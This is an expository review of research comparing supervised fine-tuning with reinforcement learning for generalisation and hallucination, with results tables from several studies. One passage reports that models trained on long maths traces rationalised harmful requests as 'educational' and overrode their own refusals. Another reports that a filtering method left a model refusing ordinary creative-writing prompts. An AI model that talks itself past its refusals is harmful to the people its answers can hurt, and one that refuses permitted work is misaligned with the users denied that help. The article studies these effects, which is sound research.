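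Kang and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called pre-memorisation accuracy. After each epoch, they had the model attempt each training problem several times and recorded the share of correct answers. They also computed the model's perplexity on the written solution. Once the perplexity fell below a threshold, they counted the solution as memorised and ignored the model's correct answers to that problem from then on. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts after one epoch, 60% after two and 100% after three, and has memorised the solution by the third. Its pre-memorisation accuracy on that problem is 60%. If it had solved the problem in none of its attempts after the first two epochs, its pre-memorisation accuracy would be zero.

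Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on GSM8K and MATH with various learning rates, dataset sizes and numbers of epochs. Average pre-memorisation accuracy predicted accuracy on test problems with an R² between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Ordinary training accuracy predicted it poorly, because runs that reached nearly 100% on the training problems differed widely on the test. The researchers chose the memorisation threshold that gave the best predictions, which inflates the R², but a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked for the others. People wrote the GSM8K solutions, so the GSM8K runs also show that a model can memorise short human-written solutions and still solve new problems of the same kind.

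Memorisation can still hide a weakness. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly 100%, but it fell well below that when the researchers made the model begin its answers with "First" or "We know that", openings the written solutions did not use. It fell most on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy, where the model seems to have learned little besides the text of the solutions. On GSM8K, adding new problems modelled on these achieved the same test accuracy with half as much data as adding problems at random.

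### The experiment behind the slogan

All of these test problems came from the same collections as the training problems. The slogan "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), which used a harder test in which the rules change. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on a card game and a navigation task.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model is given four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. The prompt includes the rule each time.

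For example, a hand might contain an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. The training rule counts the king as 10, so 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 solves it. The test rule counts the king as 13, so the same formula gives 33 and the model needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. A model can solve both versions if it reads the rule and searches for a formula. If it has learned that a king is worth 10, it will repeat 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, and the checker will reject the answer because the hand no longer contains a 10.

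In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets and chooses an action at each step. During training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northwest", but in the test it must choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

Both tasks have a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives results under the changed rules, scored by hands solved in the card task and correct steps in the navigation task.

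| Task | Shared starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, image | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In every case, RL improved performance and further SFT reduced it. The same happened when the rules stayed fixed and the images changed. After training on black cards, the RL model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%. After training in New York, the RL model's share of completed routes in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while the SFT model's fell to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the RL model completed eleven more and the SFT model one fewer.

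However, the RL model had up to five tries at each hand in the card game, with feedback from a verifier on what was wrong after each failure, whereas the SFT model trained on prompts with a single correct answer. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries, RL's gain under the changed rule was 5.99 percentage points with ten tries, 2.99 with five and 0.48 with one. Most of RL's advantage over the starting model in this game therefore depended on the repeated feedback. The feedback can't explain why SFT made the model worse than at the start.

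Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on conversations that included mistakes and the verifier's messages. Performance under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself rather than the data. But these conversations varied only the mistakes, so they still contained nothing to teach the model that the value of a king could change.

The near-total collapse in navigation may have happened because the model kept answering with compass directions, rather than because it lost spatial reasoning. In one published failure, the directions read "turn right to face northwest" and the prompt allowed only left and right turns, but the model answered "northwest". It had found the correct instruction but picked the word that would have been correct under the training rules. The sample routes all begin with a turn, and an episode ends after two failed attempts at a step. A model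 that could name only compass directions would therefore score close to zero however well it followed the route.

The sample prompts for the card game also contain an error. Kings count as 13 in the task description but still count as 10 in the answer template below it. If the actual tests used this template, every model received contradictory instructions, and a model trained on the old rule was the most likely to follow the wrong one.

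### Ignoring the rule or losing the skill

A wrong answer under a new rule can mean that the model has lost the skill or ignored the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, distinguished between these explanations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' card examples and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The SFT examples gave answers but no reasoning. Over up to 15 epochs, success with changed instructions usually rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero, as Chu and colleagues had found.

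Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" test, in which the prompt states a new rule, for example that face cards count as 5, but the grader still applies the old one. A model that has lost the skill will fail this test, while one that ignores the new rule will do as well as in training. Llama solved 71% of hands under the training rule, 0% when face cards really counted as 5, and 68% in the fake test. In Sokoban, where the new rule renamed the four commands, the figures were 92%, 0% and 90%. Llama had kept the skill but was ignoring the new instructions. Qwen behaved the same way in Sokoban but not in the card game, where it scored only 1% in the fake test.

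This happens because the SFT loss does not penalise a model when it stops using a rule that never changes. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can predict the answers equally well with or without that rule. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the instructions. In Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words in each training example and stated what each word meant. Success with unfamiliar command names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and success in the fake test fell to zero.

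For the card game, they varied the face cards' values, and in some runs they also replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning. Here are the results for Llama.

| Training | Face cards = 10 (training rule) | Face cards = 5 | 11, 12, 13 (Chu and colleagues' test) | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
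| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training with varied rules alone solves the problem when face cards count as 5, but it barely helps on the test that started the argument, where they count as 11, 12 and 13. Qwen also reached only 7% there. Those card values lie outside the range in the training hands, and a model trained on bare answers has to produce a formula with them at once, without trying out combinations first. Training with worked reasoning alone brought both models to 86%. For the card game, Lin and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the main cause of failure is missing reasoning, more than the fixed prompts they emphasise.

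Sokoban shows the opposite pattern. With renamed commands, Llama scored 21% to 43% when trained on worked reasoning alone, and 95% to 99% when varied prompts were added. Chu and colleagues' navigation test is more like the renamed-command test than the card game, so fixed prompts are a plausible explanation for the collapse in navigation, but Lin and colleagues did not run the navigation test.

The worked reasoning in their experiment came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, with the team keeping the correct answers from 16 attempts per problem. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a skill that still works under new rules, but it relied on RL to produce the solutions. The team also reported each method's best checkpoint, judged by its average over the test conditions, which hides any later decline. RL remained ahead of SFT for Llama with five cards. In Sokoban, the RL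 version of Llama solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, so beating it there is a weak test of SFT.

Lin and colleagues tested a less successful remedy, a penalty for moving the parameters away from the starting model. At its strongest, the penalty raised Llama's success with renamed Sokoban commands from zero to between 48% and 67%, but lowered its success on ordinary puzzles from 92% to 77%. It helped the model keep following instructions but stopped it from learning the task fully.

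More evidence for the value of worked reasoning comes from Countdown, a game much like GeneralPoints in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 long Countdown traces from a larger model, with many failed combinations and fresh starts. Its score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH-500, from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, and from 44.1% to 53.0% on the science questions of GPQA. The traces contained hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model must have gained mainly in how it used what it already knew. The starting model also mattered, as InternLM2.5-20B improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH-500.

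SFT can also transfer unwanted behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that their models complied more often with harmful requests after SFT on long mathematics traces. The models reasoned their way into helping, for example by calling the request educational, in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% before training. The figure was 31.0% when the team trained on the same final solutions without the long exploration. The researchers suspect that the models learn persistence from the traces and then treat their own refusal as another obstacle. A habit learned from mathematics had spread to a subject absent from the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only memorise during SFT.

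### From mathematics to other abilities

Training can also affect abilities unrelated to the task. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the reasoning traces, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. Each figure in the table is an average over four tests.

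| Tests | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, health care) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper gives RL's average score on other kinds of reasoning as 60.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%. With the corrected average, SFT achieved almost three-quarters of RL's gain on these tasks. SFT's gain was uneven, though, and its programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Its serious losses are in the last row, which covers questions about a conversation, everyday knowledge of time, following instructions and spotting false statements.

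Some of that damage probably concerns the form of the answers. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot false statements, the SFT model scored 2.3%, though guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model rarely answered in a form the grader could recognise. An example in the paper may show why. When asked for a resignation email to a boss, the SFT model produced text full of "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if the email were a mathematics problem.

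The SFT run was also short, at 1.5 epochs or about 140 updates, so it could have ended during the early dip that Ren and colleagues found in the same base model.

Huan and colleagues also compared models that other developers had released. They divided each model's average relative gain on the tasks that need little reasoning by its average relative gain in mathematics. The result was negative for all nine SFT models they list and positive for five of the six RL models. However, all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, which have more to lose. The fairest comparison in the list is between the SFT and RL versions of General-Reasoner, which share a base model. The RL version still scored much higher, at +38.9% against −56.6%.

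The measure is also unreliable when the starting score is low, because even a modest gain then becomes a huge percentage increase. For Huan and colleagues' own RL model, almost nine-tenths of the positive result comes from CoQA, the conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

Results from other fields still mostly favour RL. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL consistently better than SFT for legal translation, and cites similar findings for document classification, general translation and medical questions, where RL led by 8 points on out-of-distribution questions. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) examined the models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content. SFT quickly created highly specialised features, while RL largely kept those of the base model. Disabling a small set of features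 made the RL model worse, and amplifying them in base models improved performance on tasks outside the training data. This is good evidence that these features matter for transfer, but it doesn't show whether SFT on different data could also produce them.

### Did the two methods learn from the same data?

Even when SFT and RL start from the same list of problems, SFT trains on every solution, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the model's attempts all succeed or all fail. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this accidental filtering explains RL's advantage. Working with models that accept images, they called a training example easy if all eight attempts at it were correct, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise.

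In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to name objects in photographs and was tested out of distribution on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images. SFT on hard examples raised accuracy by 7.1 points on photographs but lowered it by 14.1 on artistic images. SFT on the same number of examples of medium difficulty raised accuracy by 7.3 points on photographs and 1.4 on artistic images. The hard examples made up 13.5% of the full dataset. Without them, SFT averaged 61.1% on four out-of-distribution tests, compared with 59.5% for RL and 57.6% for SFT on the full dataset. (The paper gives 62.1% for SFT without hard examples, but its four scores average 61.1%.) Hard examples may have hurt out-of-distribution accuracy partly because they caused much larger updates than the others, as the form of the SFT loss implies.

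However, naming an object needs little reasoning, and a label that the model never guesses may be ambiguous. When the same team trained on mathematics and science problems with reasoning traces from a larger model, ordinary SFT did slightly better than RL, averaging 53.9% against 53.1%. SFT on only the medium-difficulty examples averaged 55.3%. Filtering improved SFT again, but RL had no advantage here that filtering could explain.

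Results from text-only reasoning are similar. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues note that comparisons usually give SFT one correct solution per problem, while RL learns from several attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on mathematics problems, using eight attempts per problem. Its average score rose from 42.7% to 50.9% on mathematics and from 33.8% to 43.8% on twelve tests of other reasoning. SFT with one solution per problem did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tests.

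The researchers then brought the SFT data closer to what RL had seen, in three stages. First they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. Performance outside mathematics improved despite the smaller dataset, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about hard examples. Next they included as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all, and SFT came close to RL. Finally they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, and SFT matched RL. The wrong attempts may have helped because many of their steps were sound, and Kopiczko and colleagues also had success with wrong traces.

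The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, training on solutions from the RL-trained model transferred better than training on those from the larger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model did best. With the full 138,000 attempts, SFT on a mixture with 90% from the RL-trained model overtook RL. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, SFT did this with the help of solutions that RL had made possible.

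To find out why several solutions help, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each one. They counted 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often and, outside mathematics, solved more questions with them. This fits Sheikh's finding that training on one repeated text made a model fragile, while training on several different solutions to the same problems did not.

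Answer format also complicates the scores on MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests. It has up to ten options per question, so guessing gives roughly 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. As with HaluEval, a score as far below chance as 1.1% suggests unusable answers more than missing knowledge, and one such score can noticeably shift an average over twelve tests.

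### When the slogan holds

"SFT memorises, RL generalises" is a fair description of what happens when a model is trained on bare answers under one fixed rule and then tested under another. It also fits SFT that stops during the early dip, or that uses one solution per problem and includes many problems far beyond the model's ability. A developer can change all of these conditions without giving up SFT. The fake test can show with little effort which change is needed. A model that passes it needs more varied instructions, while one that fails both the real and the fake version probably needs worked reasoning or more training.

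In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL generalised when the starting model could already follow the format and sometimes succeed. When they applied RL to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B without SFT first, every run failed because the model rambled or started to write a computer program instead of giving a formula. RL also could not restore the lost ability of a heavily overtrained SFT model, which got less than 1% of navigation steps right under the new rule before RL.

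In the text-only comparisons where SFT matched RL under new rules or on new subjects, at least some of the training solutions came from models that had been trained with RL on the same tasks. None of these comparisons tested whether human-written solutions would do as well if the prompts were as varied and the reasoning as full.

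## Does supervised fine-tuning make models hallucinate?

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers can make it get facts wrong that it used to get right. In the experiment that established this, these errors appeared when the training set contained facts the model didn't know and training lasted long enough for the model to memorise them. That experiment and most later ones used short factual questions, so it is harder to say what happens after training on mathematical solutions.

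### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on questions such as "Where is Paris located?". The model had to answer from memory.

To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question in ten prompts, each with four different sample questions and answers. For each prompt, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token and 16 more by random sampling, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

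| Group | Base model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer correct with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random samples correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
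| Unknown | No correct answer | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100%. They then tested the fine-tuned models on questions of the same 12 kinds that were not in the training sets, so the models could answer them only with what they had learned in pretraining. Because these models always gave an answer, a lower score meant more false statements.

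The models learned known facts much faster than unknown ones. Accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when a model had learned most of the known facts in its training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts before training hardly changed this peak accuracy. After 50 epochs the models had memorised their whole training sets, and those trained with unknown facts were clearly less accurate than those trained without them. The gap grew with the share of unknown facts in the training set. Long training did little harm by itself, since a model trained only on known facts was nearly as accurate after 50 epochs as at its peak.

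The team also trained separate models on each group of questions and on the natural mixture of all four. The last two columns show accuracy on highly known test questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt.

| Training questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, stopped early | Highly known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
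| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. This is the clearest evidence that SFT can cause hallucination, because the model had reliably answered these questions before, so the errors can't be due to ignorance. With the natural mixture, where about a third of the facts were unknown, accuracy fell much less, by 1.7 points overall and 2.5 points on the highly known questions.

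The best training set consisted of maybe-known questions, which the model sometimes gets wrong. Training on them gave 69.9% accuracy on maybe-known test questions, against 60.1% after training on highly known ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on other test questions. A developer who removes every fact that the model sometimes gets wrong would therefore remove the most useful examples.

### How the number of epochs enters

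Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the results of all their mixtures after every epoch. It gives test accuracy in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

An example counts as learned once the model answers it correctly. The formula accounts for most of the variation, with an R² of 0.86.

Suppose half the facts in a training set are known, and after a few epochs the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones. These are 45% and 5% of the whole set, so the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05, or about 39.8%. If training continues until the model has learned everything, both shares are 50% and the result falls to about 36.4%. In the extra epochs, learning the remaining known facts adds 0.4 points, but learning the remaining unknown ones subtracts 3.7.

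With a training set of this kind, the researchers measured scores of 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs, a fall of 4.2 points. Using the assumed learning rates, the formula gives a similar fall of 3.4 points, but both of its scores are two to three points too low.

The number of epochs isn't in the formula, but it matters because models learn known facts first, so early epochs mostly raise accuracy and later ones mostly lower it. When trained on reasoning traces, however, Olmo3-7B did best on new problems after it had completely memorised its training text. Whether complete memorisation is harmful seems to depend on what the model memorises.

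The damage extended to seven kinds of question that were absent from training, for which the fitted formula was 36.2 + 3.2 × the known share − 3.0 × the unknown share. These effects are less than half as large as those for the kinds of question in training, but memorising the locations of unfamiliar places can still make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

As a remedy, the team replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". When stopped early, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%, so longer training no longer lowered it.

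These results come from one model and very short answers, and the worst damage appeared after far more training than the two or three epochs that are a sensible start for short solutions. They have still influenced practice. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. A 2026 study by Kaplan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new facts causes hallucinations.

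### Unfamiliar facts inside step-by-step answers

A worked solution may contain an unfamiliar fact in only one of its several steps. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested such solutions with invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. One question asks which field a person's subject belongs to. The training answer states that the person studied dentistry, then that dentistry belongs to medicine, and concludes "Medicine".

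Because the people were invented, the researchers could control what the model knew. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about some of the people through continued pretraining and withheld the facts about others. They also kept some of the known facts out of the fine-tuning data to use for testing.

The fine-tuning data covered 12 kinds of reasoning question and four kinds of direct question. In each of 12 runs, the team replaced the known people in one kind of reasoning question with unknown ones and left everything else unchanged. Average accuracy fell on every group of tests, even though the model had learned all the invented facts in them. It fell most on the kind of question that contained the unknown people. It fell more on direct questions than on the other reasoning questions, and the drop included direct questions about real people and places.

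The standard runs lasted only three epochs, so stopping within the 5 to 10 epochs that were safe for PaLM 2-S isn't always safe. One likely reason is how the unknown facts were distributed. In experiments with direct questions, Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts of one type, such as degree subjects, with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set, accuracy declined slowly at first. When they removed those known facts, so that the model saw only unknown facts of that type, accuracy fell steeply even with few unknown examples. When every fact of a type was unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type dropped by more than half.

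A small, entirely unfamiliar topic may do more damage than a larger number of unfamiliar facts spread among known ones, so the overall percentage of unfamiliar facts can be misleading. The researchers substantially reduced the damage by adding a small amount of known material at the end of training.

This experiment is closer to training on mathematics than experiments with single-word answers are, because the model learned to write out its steps. But the unfamiliar part was always a fact about a person. Training on a solution that relies on an unfamiliar theorem might have the same effect, though this experiment didn't test that.

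### Human-written answers with and without unfamiliar claims

Ordinary fine-tuning data consists of longer answers that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 opening questions and their answers from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the original answers and on several altered versions, then asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. An automatic checker split the biographies into individual claims and compared them with those pages.

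Their main method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims that the base model can't recall. A larger model splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The larger model then rewrites the training answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About a fifth of the claims that required knowledge failed this test.

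The comparison includes FLAME, a method from 2024. When a prompt asks for facts, FLAME replaces the human-written answer with one from the base model, on the assumption that a model's own answer stays within its knowledge. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT-cut, from 2025, starts from the human-written answers and removes claims that the base model gives a low probability.

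The last column of the table is a calculation from the two columns before it.

| Training answers | Refusals, of 500 | Supported claims | Supported share | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

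Recall Rewrite raised the share of claims that were supported by 20 percentage points, but its model refused half of the requests and made half as many supported claims in total. In the biographies it did write, the average number of supported claims stayed at about ten, while unsupported claims fell from 18 to 8. Even that comparison favours the method, because almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. The model may have improved mainly by declining the hard cases, which is useful but different from writing more accurately. The paper's combined score rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but it counts every refusal as a perfect answer.

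UNIT-cut provides cleaner evidence that training a model on unfamiliar claims causes it to make false ones later. The UNIT-cut model refused almost nothing and made as many supported claims as the ordinary model, but about a third fewer unsupported ones.

FLAME, which has the model write its own training answers, did slightly worse than the original human-written answers. The base model also invents facts, and FLAME trains on them. Evidence Rewrite, which checks the claims before training, raised the share of supported claims by eight points. Training a model on its own answers is not enough to prevent hallucination. However, Becker and colleagues tested only FLAME's fine-tuning stage, and the full method also includes a later stage of training on preferences.

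Recall Rewrite changes several things at once, because a larger model rewrites the answers and adds refusals. The team therefore made three more training sets from the rewritten data. Each set used the same prompts and had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets were meant to differ only in the share of claims requiring knowledge that were known.

| Known claims in training | Refusals, of 500 | Supported claims | Supported share |
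|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |

Training only on known claims clearly helped, but training on a half-known set was hardly better than training on an entirely unknown one. This doesn't fit the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found for short questions. The share of known claims also can't be the only influence. About 80% of the claims in the original answers were known, yet training on those answers led to a lower share of supported claims than training on either of the two mixtures with fewer known claims. The mixtures were smaller and included refusals, and either difference could matter.

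All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one whose other examples contained known claims went on to refuse often. Refusal examples seem to have little effect on biographies when the other examples go beyond the model's knowledge.

Other results suggest that the effect isn't limited to one model or one set of questions. With Olmo3-7B, Recall Rewrite raised the supported share of biographical claims from 37.3% to 47.3%, while refusals rose from 3 to 120. On a wider range of subjects, about half of them without Wikipedia pages, it raised the Qwen model's supported share from 76.6% to 84.2%. Adding more ordinary data didn't help. When a Qwen model was trained on Tülu 3, a much larger collection, only 34.4% of its biographical claims were supported.

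The extra caution also led to needless refusals. Recall Rewrite raised the share of questions about invented concepts that the model refused, as it should, from 43.9% to 66.3%. But the share of the model's refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. The model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, most of them requests for creative writing.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the training answers unchanged but weaken their influence by adding a penalty when the model becomes very confident in a token that states a poorly supported fact. They report better factual scores than with ordinary SFT, with general abilities largely intact. Their training answers came from the model DeepSeek-V3, so the problem isn't confined to human-written answers.

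The biography experiments compare fine-tuned models with each other, not with the base model. They show that the content of the training answers affects how much a model hallucinates, but not how much hallucination fine-tuning added.

### After training on mathematical solutions

Training on mathematical solutions can improve a model's score on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, which suggests that SFT does not make models hallucinate in general. Ren and colleagues tested their models before and after eight epochs of training on long reasoning traces. The score rose from 54.7% to 72.8% for Qwen3-14B, from 50.5% to 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 60.6% to 76.1% for InternLM2.5-20B.

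HaluEval measures how well a model detects hallucinations in text it is given. The model reads an answer, a line of dialogue or a summary, usually with reference material, and outputs yes or no to indicate whether that text contains invented information. A model can therefore score well and still invent facts when it generates its own text.

Part of the gain may also come from clearer answers. Qwen3-14B wrote an average of 5,300 tokens per answer to these yes-or-no questions before training and fewer than 600 afterwards. The base model may often have written at length without reaching a usable verdict. InternLM2.5-20B averaged only 125 tokens before training, and it gained almost as much by writing longer answers, so reasoning probably helped it judge the texts.

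TruthfulQA gives more direct evidence, because it tests what a model itself asserts. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues trained on the same mathematics problems with three kinds of solution: long traces from Qwen3-32B, the short final solutions taken from those traces, and human-written solutions. One judge model then scored whether the TruthfulQA answers were true, and another scored whether they were helpful. The table gives the share of answers judged true.

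| Training solutions | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80.1% | 84.7% | 70.3% |
| Long traces | 98.2% | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| Short final solutions from the traces | 96.3% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 76.6% | 72.5% | 58.6% |

All three models became more truthful after training on model-written solutions and less truthful after training on human-written ones. The training method was the same, so SFT by itself can't explain the decline. Length probably doesn't explain it either, because the short model-written solutions worked about as well as the long traces. The remaining differences include who wrote the solutions and how good they were. These changed together, since many of the human-written solutions were uneven or left out steps.

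A model can score well on truth by saying little, because an answer that says nothing contains no falsehood. A quarter of the way through the first epoch, when Qwen3-14B often failed to finish its answers, 87.6% of them counted as true but only 49.5% as helpful. By the end of training on either kind of model-written solution, all three models gave helpful answers more than 90% of the time, so they had not become truthful by saying less. After training on human-written solutions, InternLM2.5-20B gave helpful answers 99.0% of the time, up from 72.6%, so some of its additional false answers may have been to questions it had previously avoided. Qwen3-14B's truth score fell the least, by 3.5 points, and it moved by as much as 6 points between checkpoints, so the evidence of harm is weak for that model. Qwen3-8B's fall of 12 points is too large to dismiss in the same way.

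More epochs didn't reduce truthfulness under ordinary settings. Qwen3-14B scored 98.2% after both one and eight epochs of training on long traces. In the harshest run, with a high, constant learning rate, the score fell from 95.0% after two epochs to 85.4% after sixteen, still above the base model's 80.1%. As in the factual experiments, long training did harm only in combination with something else, but here the other factor was the learning rate.

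Training on traces didn't eliminate false statements. When asked to explain badminton, the smallest Qwen3 model in the study (1.7 billion parameters) misclassified rackets and wrongly used the tennis terms "deuce" and "advantage". This is a single example, with no answer from the base model for comparison, but it shows that a model can learn to write at length without getting its facts right.

None of these tests checks for invented facts inside a mathematical solution. A model might write that the shop gives Ana a 1 euro discount, which the problem never mentions, and subtract it from the price. Or it might cite a theorem that doesn't exist. HaluEval and TruthfulQA wouldn't detect either error. Mathematics benchmarks usually grade only the final answer, so they would count the invented discount as an ordinary mistake and miss the invented theorem if the answer was right.

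To measure such inventions, researchers would have to check every step of a model's solutions before and after SFT, and separate unsupported premises from arithmetic slips. Becker and colleagues examined individual errors on GSM8K to find out why their fine-tuned Recall Rewrite model scored slightly lower than one trained with ordinary SFT (81.3% against 83.6%). They found ordinary reasoning slips and no refusals, but didn't count invented premises or compare the errors with the base model's.

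## Why would imitating correct answers produce false ones?

Most of the answers in these training sets were correct, so a model that gives false answers after training can't simply be copying them. Researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the writers answered confidently because they knew the answers, and the model learns to answer confidently even without the relevant knowledge. The second is that storing new facts damages old ones. The first should lead to false answers on questions the model could never answer correctly, and the second on questions it used to get right.

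### Confidence without knowledge

AI safety researchers were already discussing the habit explanation in 2021, as a weakness of behaviour cloning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented it to a wider audience in talks in 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns this graph into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model has this fact from pretraining, so it learns to answer from its stored facts. Then suppose the data includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", was not in the pretraining data. The training answer is correct, but the model has no stored fact to base it on, so it learns to answer whether or not it has the fact.

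Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and described what can happen when a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know. It may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise from the example, as its developers hope, and learn to make things up. Goldberg limits the argument to questions the model has to answer from its own knowledge. He expects SFT to work well when the prompt supplies the text to summarise or translate, because the prompt then contains everything the human writer needed.

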